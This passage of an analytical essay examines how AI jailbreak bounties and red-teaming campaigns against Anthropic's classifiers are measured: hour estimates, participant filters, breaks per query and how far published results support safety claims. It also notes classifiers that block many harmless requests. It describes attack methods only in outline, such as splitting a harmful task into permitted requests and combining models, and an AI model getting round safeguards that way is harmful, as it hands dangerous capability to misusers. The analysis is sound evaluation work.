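To choose the bucket length, Sharma and colleagues asked participants partway through the program how many hours they had worked, and received 69 usable answers. They then chose the length that brought the estimated total for those 69 people closest to their reported total. If the person in the example had been the only respondent and had reported an hour and a half, the best length would have been 30 minutes. They applied the fitted length to the whole program's logs to get the central estimate of 4,720 hours.

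This method estimates a group's total hours better than one person's. It undercounts the time of someone who thinks for 40 minutes between queries and may overcount the time of someone who sends a query every few minutes, but these errors partly cancel across a large group.

Sharma and colleagues calculated the 90 percent interval, from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, by resampling the survey answers 100,000 times. They tested whether such intervals were wide enough by repeatedly fitting the bucket length to 45 respondents and predicting the hours reported by the other 24. To include the reported total 90 percent of the time, they had to stretch the interval from the usual 5th and 95th percentiles to roughly the 0.05th and 99.95th, which doubles its width for a bell-shaped distribution. Without this check, they would have published a much narrower range that overstated the precision of their estimate.

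### Errors the interval leaves out

The check compared predictions with self-reported hours, so it could not detect exaggeration. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that relying on self-reports may make the estimate too high. They told participants that the $50 survey payment did not depend on the hours reported, which removed the financial reason to exaggerate, but people may still misremember or want to look hard-working. If everyone overstated their hours by 25 percent, the central estimate would fall to about 3,800 and the interval to 2,600–5,900. The headline of "over 3,000 hours" is fairly safe, because participants would have to overstate their hours by more than 57 percent on average to bring the central estimate below 3,000.

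Survey respondents may also have worked differently from the rest. If they were more committed and spent longer on each query, the fitted bucket would be too long for everyone else, and the total would be too high.

Work away from the system is harder to count. Anthropic's logs don't record an evening that a participant spends reading about jailbreaks or practising on another company's model. The survey captures some of this time if respondents included it in their answers, because the fitted buckets then become longer. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026), from another field, gives an idea of how much time planning can take. It describes an attempt to identify people in anonymized search data, in which strategy and planning took 98 of the 283 hours, or 35 percent. Including those hours raised the average from 2.0 to 3.0 hours per hit.

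Automated queries cause the opposite error, since a script can fill buckets when nobody is working. Sharma and colleagues recalculated the total without queries sent at more than 1.5 times the fastest manual rate, and the central estimate changed by less than 150 hours, or about 3 percent. Fast scripts therefore made little difference in 2024. But a script that sent one query a minute overnight would be slow enough to pass this check and add eight hours of apparent human work.

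*Constitutional Classifiers++* uses the same method with five-minute buckets and reports 1,736 hours for Anthropic's newest system, or about 20,800 buckets. Participants made about 198,000 attempts, so if both figures cover the same people, they averaged nine or ten queries per bucket, about one every 30 seconds. This is fast for people reading long technical replies, and suggests that some used scripts or ran several conversations at once.

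Short buckets also count little of the time people spend thinking. Someone who sends a query every ten minutes throughout a working day would be credited with only half of it. The 1,736 hours may therefore understate the time spent on careful work, and they aren't directly comparable to the 4,720 hours from 2024, which were measured differently.

### Who counts as a red-teamer

Developers also have to remove people who signed up and did nothing, or who used free access for something else. Anthropic has used a different filter each time.

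To count as active in 2024, a participant needed at least 15 queries and three blocks. The prototype blocked about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so a person asking 15 innocent questions would have had roughly a 99 percent chance of being blocked at least three times. The block requirement therefore did little to separate attackers from other users, and the filter removed mainly people who had sent few queries. With a classifier that rarely blocks ordinary requests, the same requirement would separate the two groups much better, but it could also remove an attacker who was good at avoiding blocks.

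For the February 2025 contest, Anthropic counted only people who had passed at least one question. A footnote to its announcement gives the figures for everyone.

| | Passed at least one question | All users |
|---|---|---|
| People | 339 | 13,960 |
| Chats | More than 300,000 | More than 800,000 |
| Estimated hours | About 3,700 | More than 10,000 |
| Share who passed all eight questions | 1.2% | 0.03% |

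Anthropic's filter is a reasonable shortcut for measuring how the system performed against people with jailbreaking experience. The people it left out spent only about half an hour each on average. But the filter selects people by their results, so it also removes anyone who worked for days on the first question and failed, and those failures are evidence that the safeguard worked. The contest produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours if we count only the people who passed the filter, or one in more than 10,000 hours if we count everyone.

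The 2026 paper's filter counts only users who had more than 5 percent of their queries refused by the classifiers, so it can exclude a skilled attacker. Suppose he practises on a model without classifiers and sends the guarded model only prompts he expects to get through. If the classifiers refuse 40 of his 1,000 queries, his refusal rate is 4 percent and none of his queries count. If someone else sends 1,000 openly harmful requests and has 600 refused, all 1,000 count, although they tested the safeguard much less.

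If the skilled attacker reports a break, it presumably still counts, because the paper describes the filter as applying to queries. Leaving out his queries then inflates the discovery rate and makes the safeguard look weaker. If he fails, leaving them out also inflates the rate, and the published total omits some of the best evidence that the safeguard can resist a careful person.

The filter also complicates comparisons, because who passes the filter depends partly on the safeguard under test. The next table shows three participants who together find one break.

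| Participant | Queries | Refused by classifier A | Refused by a stricter classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 3,000 | 8% | 10% |
| 3 | 2,000 | 4% | 6% |
| Queries counted | | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Breaks per thousand queries | | 0.125 | 0.100 |

Participants did the same work and found the same break, but classifier B's rate is 20 percent lower because its extra refusals add the third participant to the count.

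The rule can also count queries that have nothing to do with red-teaming. If someone sends 1,000 attacks, of which the classifiers refuse 300, and 4,000 ordinary coding requests, their refusal rate is 6 percent. All 5,000 queries then count, so this person appears to have done five times as much red-teaming as they really did.

### Four systems compared

Anthropic used these query counts to compare four safeguards. The last-generation system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The exchange classifier reads both together, which makes a disguised answer easier to recognize. The two-stage system saves money by screening everything with a small classifier and passing only suspicious exchanges to a better one. The production-grade system does the first screening with a probe that reads the guarded model's internal activity.

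The table uses Anthropic's high-risk threshold of more than five of eight questions answered. The last column gives intervals calculated from the published counts.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
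| Production grade | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

Anthropic prefers the rate to a raw count because the systems received different amounts of red-teaming. Participants found five serious breaks in the two-stage system and two in the exchange classifier, but they sent the two-stage system two and a half times as many queries. The number of serious breaks per query was almost the same for both systems.

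Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post for general readers, says that the production-grade rate is the lowest of any technique the company has evaluated and that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half. Both statements match the table, but neither the post nor the paper's main comparison gives a margin of error for these rates.

The usual way to estimate one is to assume that breaks occur independently and at a constant average rate, in which case their number follows a Poisson distribution. For the production-grade system, the top of the interval is the rate at which one break or none would be a 2.5 percent fluke. If the expected number of breaks is m, that means

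e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.025

The solution is m ≈ 5.57, and dividing by 198 thousand queries gives about 0.028 breaks per thousand queries. At the bottom of the interval, the probability of finding at least one break is 2.5 percent, so m ≈ 0.025 and the rate is about 0.0001 per thousand.

All four intervals overlap. The production-grade interval contains the last-generation system's measured rate, and the ranking depends on very few attacks. One more success against the production-grade system would have doubled its rate to 0.0101 and moved it from first place to third. One more success against the exchange classifier would have reduced its improvement over the last generation from 53 percent to 29 percent.

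Two systems can differ even when their intervals overlap, so the difference is worth testing directly. Participants found 14 breaks in the last-generation and production-grade systems combined. If both systems had the same underlying rate, those breaks would on average be split between them in proportion to their queries, and the production-grade system would get one or none about 15 percent of the time. That is weak evidence of an improvement. The three newer systems combined had eight breaks in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the last generation. If nothing had improved, the newer systems would do this well less than 5 percent of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the newer designs are better as a group, though grouping them after seeing the results makes it look stronger than it is.

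Anthropic also emphasizes that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production-grade system. Four of the 13 breaks in the last-generation system got all eight questions answered. At that rate, a system no better than the old one would have yielded about 1.1 such attacks on average over 198,000 queries, with a 32 percent chance of yielding none.

### Discovery times

The paper also gives the time that finders reported spending on their attacks, but the published figures cover different groups of attacks.

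| System | Reported time | Attacks included |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 27 hours on average | The four that got all eight questions answered |
| Exchange classifier | 100 hours | The one that got all eight answered |
| Two-stage | 33 hours on average | All five high-risk vulnerabilities |
| Production grade | 30 hours | The only high-risk vulnerability |

The exchange classifier's 100 hours is the time for only one of its two serious breaks, so it doesn't show that this system was the hardest to break. *Constitutional Classifiers++* says the production-grade system had the longest minimum discovery time of the four, at 30 hours. The exchange classifier's other break must therefore have taken less than 30 hours.

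The minimum is a poor measure for this comparison because it tends to fall as participants find more breaks. Suppose finding times vary like waiting times for a random event and average 30 hours for every system. The expected minimum is then 30 hours with one break, 15 with two, 6 with five and a little over 2 with thirteen. The production-grade system would probably have the highest minimum even if its breaks were no harder to find. The paper acknowledges that such measures depend more on the volume of red-teaming than the rate does.

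### What changed besides the safeguard

Anthropic changed payments, questions, practice material and access between the second and third systems, and together these changes could have raised or lowered the number of breaks found per query. Better-paid and better-prepared people should find more breaks per query. Free access should lower the rate, because people who don't have to save credits can send more queries for each idea.

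The sharpest contrast, between the last-generation and production-grade systems, therefore mixes the effects of new classifiers and new rules. Comparisons within each set of rules are fairer but contain even fewer breaks. If the last-generation system and the exchange classifier had the same underlying rate, the exchange classifier would get two or fewer of their combined 15 breaks about 25 percent of the time. On the same assumption for the two-stage and production-grade systems, the chance of a result at least as favorable to the newer one is about 51 percent, so these counts provide no real evidence that the production-grade system is harder to break than its predecessor.

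The guarded models also differed. The last-generation classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems protected Claude Opus 4, and the production-grade system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper argues that the difference in models mattered little for the first comparison, because earlier tests had found that the classifiers provide most of the protection. That is plausible, although a more capable model may be better at following a complicated disguised request, which would help the attacker.

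The newer systems as a group did not get their lower discovery rates by refusing more ordinary requests. A developer can make any classifier harder to beat by having it refuse more, but the last-generation system had the highest discovery rate even though it refused the most. It refused 0.073 percent of production traffic, compared with between 0.036 and 0.050 percent for the newer systems. The production-grade system did refuse more than the two-stage system, so stricter blocking could explain some of any difference between those two.

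### When dividing by queries misleads

Dividing breaks by queries works well if each query has about the same chance of producing a break. But if someone finds an attack in 10,000 careful queries and then runs a script that sends 90,000 slight variations of a failed prompt, the rate falls by a factor of ten even though the script has hardly tested the safeguard. A program that attracts more automation will tend to report a lower rate for this reason alone.

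Breaks are also unlikely to be independent, because one trick can produce several of them. If the 13 breaks in the last-generation system came from only five separate discoveries, the uncertainty would be much larger. The upper end of a 95 percent interval is about three times the lower end for 13 independent events, but about seven times for five.

The rate also depends on the length of the campaign. If people find the easy weaknesses early, it falls as testing continues. A safeguard that yields four breaks in its first 200,000 queries and two in the next 500,000 would have a rate of 0.020 per thousand queries after the first period and 0.0086 after both. The last-generation system had the highest rate despite receiving the most queries, which makes its result look worse. The production-grade system received the fewest queries, so its low rate may partly reflect long attacks that nobody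 had time to complete.

Measuring by hours avoids some of the trouble with scripts but brings back the uncertainty of the buckets. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines "discovery rate" as unique, validated vulnerabilities per unit of time, so the term can refer to different quantities. By that kind of measure, Anthropic's production-grade result is one break in 1,736 hours. Counting only unique vulnerabilities would exclude repeated versions of the same trick, if reviewers could agree on which attacks were the same.

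In its discussion of attack success rates, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that Anthropic once described red-teaming as a "qualitative approach" that could come before quantitative evaluation. A bounty encourages people to abandon what fails and pursue what works. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it means the queries are not a random sample of attacks, and no statistical interval can correct for that.

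The rate of one break in 198,000 queries also doesn't show how many queries an attacker would need. The person who found the production-grade break reported 30 hours of work, which would be about 3,400 queries at the program's average pace. Other participants sent the rest without finding a serious break. An attacker with the finder's skill might need only a few thousand queries, while a less skilled one might send 198,000 without succeeding.

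## Comparing results from the same family of safeguards

A safeguard can look strong in one program and weak in another because the result also depends on who attacked it, how long they tried and what the organizers counted as a success. Anthropic's classifiers are the best example because the company has had people red-team at least six versions. The table groups the four later systems into two pairs because Anthropic changed its rules between the second and third of these four.

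| | 2024 bounty | February 2025 contest | Later campaigns, first two systems | Later campaigns, two newest systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Prototype input and output classifiers | Updated input and output classifiers | Last generation; exchange classifier | Two-stage; production grade |
| Ordinary traffic refused | About 44% | About 0.4 points more than with no classifiers, for a similar system | 0.073%; 0.038% | 0.036%; 0.050% |
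| Questions | Ten, on several kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons | Eight, on several kinds of weapon | Eight, four of them new |
| Bar | One report passes all ten | Pass all eight; separate prize for a universal jailbreak | More than five of eight for a serious break | More than five of eight for a serious break |
| Top prize | $15,000 | None at first, then $20,000 | From $25,000 | $35,000 |
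| Entry | By invitation | Open to anyone | Bounty participants | Bounty participants |
| Feedback | Which answers passed, usually with one retry | Automatic grader, with reruns | Largely as in 2024 | Practice questions and rubrics |
| Duration | Two months | Seven days | Not stated | Not stated |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Four passed all eight, one with a universal jailbreak | Four attacks passed all eight; one did | No universal jailbreak in the bounty for either |

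No two columns differ in just one row, so few of the differences in results can be traced to a single factor. The bottom row alone is therefore not enough to conclude that Anthropic's classifiers got worse in early 2025 and then recovered. Even the first pair of later campaigns may not be a fair comparison. Anthropic ran an invitation-only bounty until May 18, 2025, and moved its participants to a new one four days later. If these were the campaigns for the last-generation system and the exchange classifier, many of the second system's attackers had already practised on the first, which should have made the second look weaker.

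### The prototype and its successor

The 2024 bounty and the February 2025 contest differed most in the safeguards they tested. The 2024 prototype blocked many attacks because it blocked so many requests of every kind, so the 2024 result was not evidence about a safeguard that customers would use.

The prototype may not have been the stronger of the two, however. Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of queries from the bounty against an improved version that refused about 1.74 percent of ordinary traffic, and fewer of the attacks succeeded than against the prototype. They caution that the comparison may overstate the improved version's robustness, because participants had not aimed these attacks at it.

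Sharma and colleagues also tested updated classifiers for chemical weapons with automatically generated attacks. The attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 86 percent of the time without the classifiers and 4.4 percent of the time with them. No single technique got all ten test questions answered, which they took as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks. Within a week of the announcement, someone in the contest had found a universal jailbreak for what appears to have been the same system or a closely related one. Contestants could change their attacks after a failure, which a test with a fixed set of attacks doesn't allow.

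The two human results also differ less than they seem to. Participants spent about 4,720 hours in the 2024 program, on the central estimate, and about 3,700 in the contest. If both systems yielded universal jailbreaks at the same hourly rate, and participants found one across the two programs, there would be a 44 percent chance that it turned up in the contest. Finding one in the contest and none in 2024 is therefore almost no evidence that the second system was weaker.

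The contrast is stronger for passing every question, which four people or teams did in the contest and no report did in the 2024 bounty. If the success rates were equal, all four successes would fall in the contest only about 4 percent of the time. But contestants could work through the questions one at a time, using a different jailbreak for each, while a 2024 report had to contain passing answers to all ten. Contestants also had fewer questions, a single subject and a grader they could rerun. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Anthropic later said that the first-generation classifiers "came close" to preventing universal jailbreaks, which fits both results.

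### Seven days in February

Anthropic opened the contest, which it called a demo, on February 3, 2025. Participants had to get through eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons, and could not win any money. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* reports that some people accused the company of getting volunteers to do its security testing. It quotes one X user who wrote, "So you're having the community do your work for you with no reward", and who objected that the work would help Anthropic profit more from closed models.

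On launch day, VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reported that the contest interface also had a bug that let people, including Pliny the Liberator, advance through the levels without jailbreaking the model. When the article was published, nobody had broken the model by Anthropic's definition.

The bug made a participant's level an unreliable sign of what they had achieved, though it did not weaken the classifiers. Anthropic's count of 339 participants covers people who passed the first question, so any false passes there could have inflated it. In its main account of the results, Anthropic discusses the grader's errors but not this bug. The 2024 bounty had a more serious software error, which leaked text after the classifier had flagged it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* lists reliable infrastructure among its lessons, because bugs found during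 development and red-teaming had worked as jailbreaks.

Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, the page for a podcast interview with Pliny, says he turned down Anthropic's challenge, which implies that he did not stay to compete for a prize. The page describes the group he leads, a collective of 28 hackers, as committed to radical transparency and open-source security work. Someone with those priorities might have stayed away regardless of the prize.

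On February 5, Anthropic announced a $10,000 reward for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic gave no reason in its change log. The complaints may have contributed to the decision, since they were public and the announcement came only two days after the opening.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. On February 9, Anthropic researcher Jan Leike posted that one participant had passed them all but nobody had found a universal jailbreak, The Decoder reported. By the close on February 10, four participants had passed every level, including a two-person team with a universal jailbreak. The team won the $20,000, and the first participant to finish won the $10,000.

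Leike put the effort so far at about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours. Four days later, Anthropic's final report gave more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours for the 339 participants. If both totals cover the same group, that group did almost nothing on the last day, which is unlikely with $20,000 still on offer. Anthropic may have reused the earlier estimate or changed whom it counted. Either way, the published totals are a poor measure of the work done before the first success.

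### Whether the prize made the difference

Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week, so a change in the safeguard can't explain the successes on the sixth and seventh days. By then, participants had had more time and the company had offered money, and the published results can't separate the effects of the two.

The timing fits both explanations. The four complete attacks on the last-generation system in Anthropic's later campaigns took 27 hours on average. To put in 27 hours by February 8, someone who started on February 3 would have to work about five and a half hours a day. Someone who joined for the money on February 5 would have to work nine hours a day, which is possible for a person who takes time off work.

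The order of the successes doesn't show whether the prize rules influenced the results either. After the first person finished, the only announced prize left was for a universal jailbreak, and someone then found one. But universal jailbreaks are harder to find, so one would probably have come later even without a prize. Participants could also have learned from one another, because the questions were public and people were discussing the contest on social media.

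The evidence about time is somewhat better. Nobody finished in under five days, with or without a prize on offer, so these participants evidently needed most of the week. Nobody knows whether they also needed the incentive of a prize. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing the hours worked each day and the four winners' start dates. The prize would look less important if all four had been working steadily since February 3, but decisive if total hours had jumped on February 5 and the winners had started that day.

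### One system, two groups of attackers

The two-stage classifier offers a cleaner comparison because two groups attacked the same system and got different results. Participants in Anthropic's bounty found five serious breaks but no universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

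If the safeguard was the same for both groups, its strength can't explain the difference. The paper does not name the experts, but it thanks Britain's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the research organization FAR.AI for testing versions of the system, so some of the experts may have worked there. Salaried staff can keep going after a bounty participant would have quit because the likely reward no longer justified the time. They also have more reason to spend weeks building a tool that may never produce anything.

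Part of the contrast may come from the wording. For the other three systems in the paper, Anthropic says whether any attack got all eight questions answered at half the detail of an unguarded model. For the two-stage system, it says that no attack did so at a *similar* level of detail, which is a higher standard. One of the five serious breaks could therefore have met the lower standard Anthropic applied to the last-generation system. Anthropic doesn't say in the footnote which standard the experts met, how many hours they worked or whether they used the same eight questions.

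Even so, given the footnote, the bounty shows only that these participants, working for this prize, did not find a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system. It does not show that people couldn't find one with reasonable effort. The result still has some value if the attackers a developer fears are isolated novices, because the bounty participants were probably more capable than most of them. An organized group with money and programmers is closer to the experts, and once it has built a tool, it can give that tool to novices.

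Anthropic now relies on the same kind of evidence for the production-grade system: bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for it either. But they sent it only about a third as many queries as the two-stage system, and the paper reports no result from outside experts. The production-grade system may well be better, but a larger bounty campaign with the same rules has already missed a universal jailbreak once.

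These results don't show how often bounties miss a universal jailbreak that exists. Participants found one in the February 2025 system, the last-generation system and the exchange classifier, and missed one in the two-stage system. The true success rate could be much lower than three in four. Outsiders know that the first three systems had a universal jailbreak only because participants found it. If bounties had missed others, and no expert had looked, nobody would know.

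### Bounty results in the case for releasing a model

In its June 2026 launch post for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. Outside organizations it had hired had also found none on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. But Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. This is a second case in which specialists appear to have got further than bounty participants against the same model, although the institute's progress fell short of a universal jailbreak.

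Anthropic deserves credit for mentioning the institute's progress in a launch announcement. However, the post gives only the number of hours and the outcome of the bounty, not the prize, entry terms, tasks or grading method.

A 1,000-hour test is also fairly small. In the February 2025 contest, 339 participants found one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. At that rate, a 1,000-hour bounty on Fable 5 would turn up an average of 0.27 universal jailbreaks, and about 76 percent of the time it would turn up none. A safeguard no better than the contest's, which was broken in a week, would therefore usually pass. The two tests covered different subjects, so this is only a rough guide to scale.

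The safeguard was also very cautious. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and that the classifiers caught most requests about biology and chemistry. The production-grade system from *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused 0.05 percent of queries. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects, but Fable 5's safeguards clearly interfere with ordinary work more often. As with the 2024 prototype, some of the robustness comes from blocking harmless requests.

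Anthropic had changed its definition of a universal jailbreak again. The launch post describes one as any prompt, script or harness (software that runs the model) that lets someone use the model as if its safeguards were not there. This definition is broader than one limited to a single prompt because it includes software, but it might exclude a jailbreak that got answers on most of a subject and still met some refusals.

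The definition soon mattered, because the US government restricted Fable 5 that month over a cybersecurity jailbreak. While the model was unavailable, Willison noticed that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak of the underlying Mythos model. Both positions could be reasonable, since a narrow jailbreak can be serious enough to worry a government. But a reader who had taken "no universal jailbreaks" to mean "no serious jailbreaks" would have been surprised by the restriction.

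Anthropic also rejected at least one public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, the company examined the researcher's examples and decided that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that others contained only general information that was already public. The switch to Opus 4.8 might explain the first group, because someone could get an answer without realizing which model had written it. Under Anthropic's standard, none of these outputs would count as a break, but they would in a program that counted any forbidden-looking reply.

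After the government lifted the restrictions, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* called for a common standard for judging how severe a jailbreak is. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were helping write it. Along with its draft of the standard, Anthropic announced that it had opened a HackerOne program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

### The system card for Fable 5.1

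Developers publish system cards to describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on September 1, says that the company has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of that model or of Fable 5. The card's example of critical severity is a jailbreak that is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that gives attackers a large advantage. A universal jailbreak known only to a few experts might not qualify, so the new claim does not rule one out.

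The card's section on resistance to cyber jailbreaks contains no bounty results, although the HackerOne program for Fable 5 was already open. It reports tests by outside firms, which got quite different numbers from the same model. Testers at Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for two of 200 questions, both on subjects with legitimate as well as harmful uses.

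The Trajectory Labs result shows how much the number of breaks can depend on the rule for counting them. The testers spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce known software attacks. Anthropic reviewed the 11 candidate breaks and found that one was work its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that the policy allows individually. Six of those ten sessions produced no working attack, and the other four did so only with the help of a second, less capable model. Anthropic concluded that nobody had obtained a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone.

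A real attacker can use two models, so the four sessions deserve attention even though they don't meet that criterion. Anthropic plays them down by saying it expects less capable models to produce comparable results without help. The card presents this only as an expectation. It would be a good answer if someone had tested it by giving the same testers the weaker model alone for the same amount of time. The card does explain what happened to every candidate, so readers can disagree with the count, which they could not do with the Fable 5 bounty.

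The card also contains a better comparison between models, from an automated test in which one model attacks another. Each attempt allows up to 400 calls, and the attacker can go back and try again after a refusal. When Anthropic replaced some of the tasks and upgraded the grader, it also reran the test on three earlier models. Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5 under identical rules. Repeating a human bounty for every older model would cost far more, and the participants would remember what had worked.

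OpenAI has published its bounty rules in more detail than Anthropic did for Fable 5. Its biology bounty announcements describe the test, the prize and the entry terms, but contain no results because they precede the testing. Readers who later find a bounty result in an OpenAI system card should check which announcement applied, because the company changed the number of questions and the conditions for winning several times within a year.

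### Questions to ask about a published result

The table applies the same questions to three of Anthropic's claims, using the paper, launch post or system card in which each appears.

| Question | Production-grade classifiers | Fable 5 bounty | Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much ordinary use does the safeguard interrupt? | 0.05% of queries | Under 5% of sessions | Fewer false alarms than Fable 5 at launch |
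| What counted as success? | More than five of eight answers; all eight for a universal jailbreak | Using the model as if it had no safeguards | A working attack from Fable 5.1 alone |
| Who took part, and for what reward? | Bounty participants, for up to $35,000 | Outside participants, reward not given | A contracted firm, fee not given |
| What feedback did they get? | Practice questions and rubrics | Not given | Refusals of openly harmful requests; other feedback not given |
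| How much work did they do? | 1,736 hours, 198,000 queries | Over 1,000 hours | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests |
| How close did they come? | One attack passed more than five questions | Not given | Four working attacks with a second model's help |
| How did other testers do? | Not given | AI Security Institute made progress | Two other firms found little of use |

A missing answer limits the conclusions a result can support, though it isn't evidence that the safeguard is weak. For example, outsiders can't tell whether participants in the Fable 5 bounty failed completely or came within one task of success. The row on other testers is the easiest to overlook because the relevant fact may be in a footnote, as it was for the two-stage classifier.

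It also matters whether a weaker safeguard would have passed the same test. Anthropic's automated test comes close to showing this, because the company ran it on several models under the same rules. Its human programs provide less evidence. In the 2024 bounty, no second group attacked a model with refusal training alone, so nobody knows how quickly the participants would have found a universal jailbreak without the classifiers.

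## Writing rules whose result can support a risk judgement

Companies were drawing conclusions from unclaimed prizes long before language models. A company would offer a large sum to anyone who broke its encryption, nobody would claim it, and the company would announce that its product was secure. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) argued in "The Fallacy of Cracking Contests," an essay in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, that this was a terrible way to demonstrate security.

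### Schneier's objections

His first complaint was that the contest rules were unfair. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the secret key, and they count any weakness as a result, even one that would take too long to exploit. A contest might give entrants only an encrypted file and pay only someone who decrypted it. The designers of the FEAL cipher held such a contest in the mid-1980s. Nobody won, although cryptographers have broken the cipher in several ways.

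Anthropic has partly met this objection. It told its 2024 participants how the system was built and paid them for partial success, so it learned about near misses. OpenAI required a single prompt that gets the model to answer every question, which is closer to the FEAL contest.

Schneier also objected that nobody controls the analysis. If ten people work 100 hours each, they may all try the same things, and some may be incompetent. AI developers now screen applicants and log queries, which helps with competence. But they publish total hours without saying how many different approaches participants tried. Anthropic could probably count the approaches in its later campaigns, since it required participants to document how they developed their attacks.

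Schneier's third complaint was about money. At $125 an hour, a $10,000 prize covered two weeks of a competent cryptanalyst's time, with no guarantee of winning. He thought experts were better off doing paid analysis or work they could publish. Prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so OpenAI's $50,000 would cover about five weeks at the equivalent rate. But the jailbreak bounties' confidentiality agreements make publishable work more attractive, so the bounties have done little to address his complaint.

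*Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a reply on the Cypherpunks mailing list, added that a successful attacker may keep quiet until the product ships and then use the method for a larger reward. This objection applied to Anthropic's 2024 bounty because it tested a prototype. Anthropic now tests the released system, which removes the reason to wait for a launch, but a jailbreaker may still save a method for the next model.

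Schneier allowed some exceptions, such as the RSA factoring challenges, which worked because researchers already wanted to factor large numbers. He generally trusted ciphers that experts had analyzed for years. AI safeguards can't easily earn trust that way, because developers replace them every few months.

An unclaimed prize is some evidence that a safeguard can't be broken, and it is stronger evidence when the program was likely to find a break. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone could break its safeguard. If its program would find an existing break 60 percent of the time, an unclaimed prize lowers that chance to 29 percent. If the program would find it only 10 percent of the time, the chance falls to 47 percent. The rules should therefore make it likely that participants will find a break if there is one.

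### The safety case and the evasion curve

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written with help from researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), presents one for a hypothetical developer. Its main claim is that the model with its safeguards does not raise expected harm above a stated threshold. To support this claim, the developer has to show that red-teaming gives a cautious estimate of the safeguards' strength, and that the developer would respond in time if the safeguards weakened.

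The threat in their example is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. Red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests that represents what this person would need. The developer scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer).

Each red-teamer's result is a safeguard evasion curve, which plots the number of requests answered against the time spent getting past the safeguards. Suppose one red-teamer gets a first answer after 5 hours, a fourth after 40 and an eighth after 110. Another gets nothing for 60 hours, then all eight answers in the next five hours. The second person has evidently found a universal jailbreak, but a test that closed after 50 hours would have recorded no success for them. The full curves are much more informative than the result of a conventional bounty,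 which records only whether anyone reached one point on the curve before the deadline.

Clymer and colleagues measure the effect of account bans separately, because actually banning red-teamers would waste their time. In the main test, red-teamers learn when they would have lost an account, and each loss adds a penalty to their recorded hours. A second team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account, and experts estimate the effect of illegal methods the team can't try. If opening a new account takes five hours, a red-teamer who would have lost four accounts gets a 20-hour penalty.

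Developers may need to update safeguards more often during a red-teaming test than in deployment. In one example, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get every answer before the next update, while a real novice could use only a few answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore updates the safeguards after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

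### Choosing, paying and equipping the red team

Clymer and colleagues recommend using both contractors hired for their skill at evading safeguards and bounty participants, who bring more varied ideas. On average, the red-teamers should be more capable than the novices they stand in for. If they are, the time they need is a cautious estimate of the time a novice would need.

Red-teamers should earn more for raising their curves. Contractors get a flat wage and a bonus for success, while bounty participants are paid only for answered requests. Neither group should be able to earn more by taking less care to avoid detection, so the bans they would have received count against them. Contractors should own no shares in the developer, since finding a serious break could delay a profitable release.

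The paper also suggests dropping contractors who do much worse than the rest, to keep the others motivated. But the red-teamer who found a universal jailbreak after 60 hours would have looked like the worst in the group for most of that time, and people who fear dismissal may prefer attacks that quickly produce a few answers.

The rules on tools and access should let red-teamers do anything the novice could. They may reword or split up a request, combine parts of several replies, and take the requests in any order. They can also use other AI models, search social media for jailbreaks, and spend a cash budget, including on black-market jailbreaks. This partly accounts for cooperation among attackers, because red-teamers can use methods that others have shared or sold, but it would still miss jailbreaks that circulate only among friends.

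### From hours to risk

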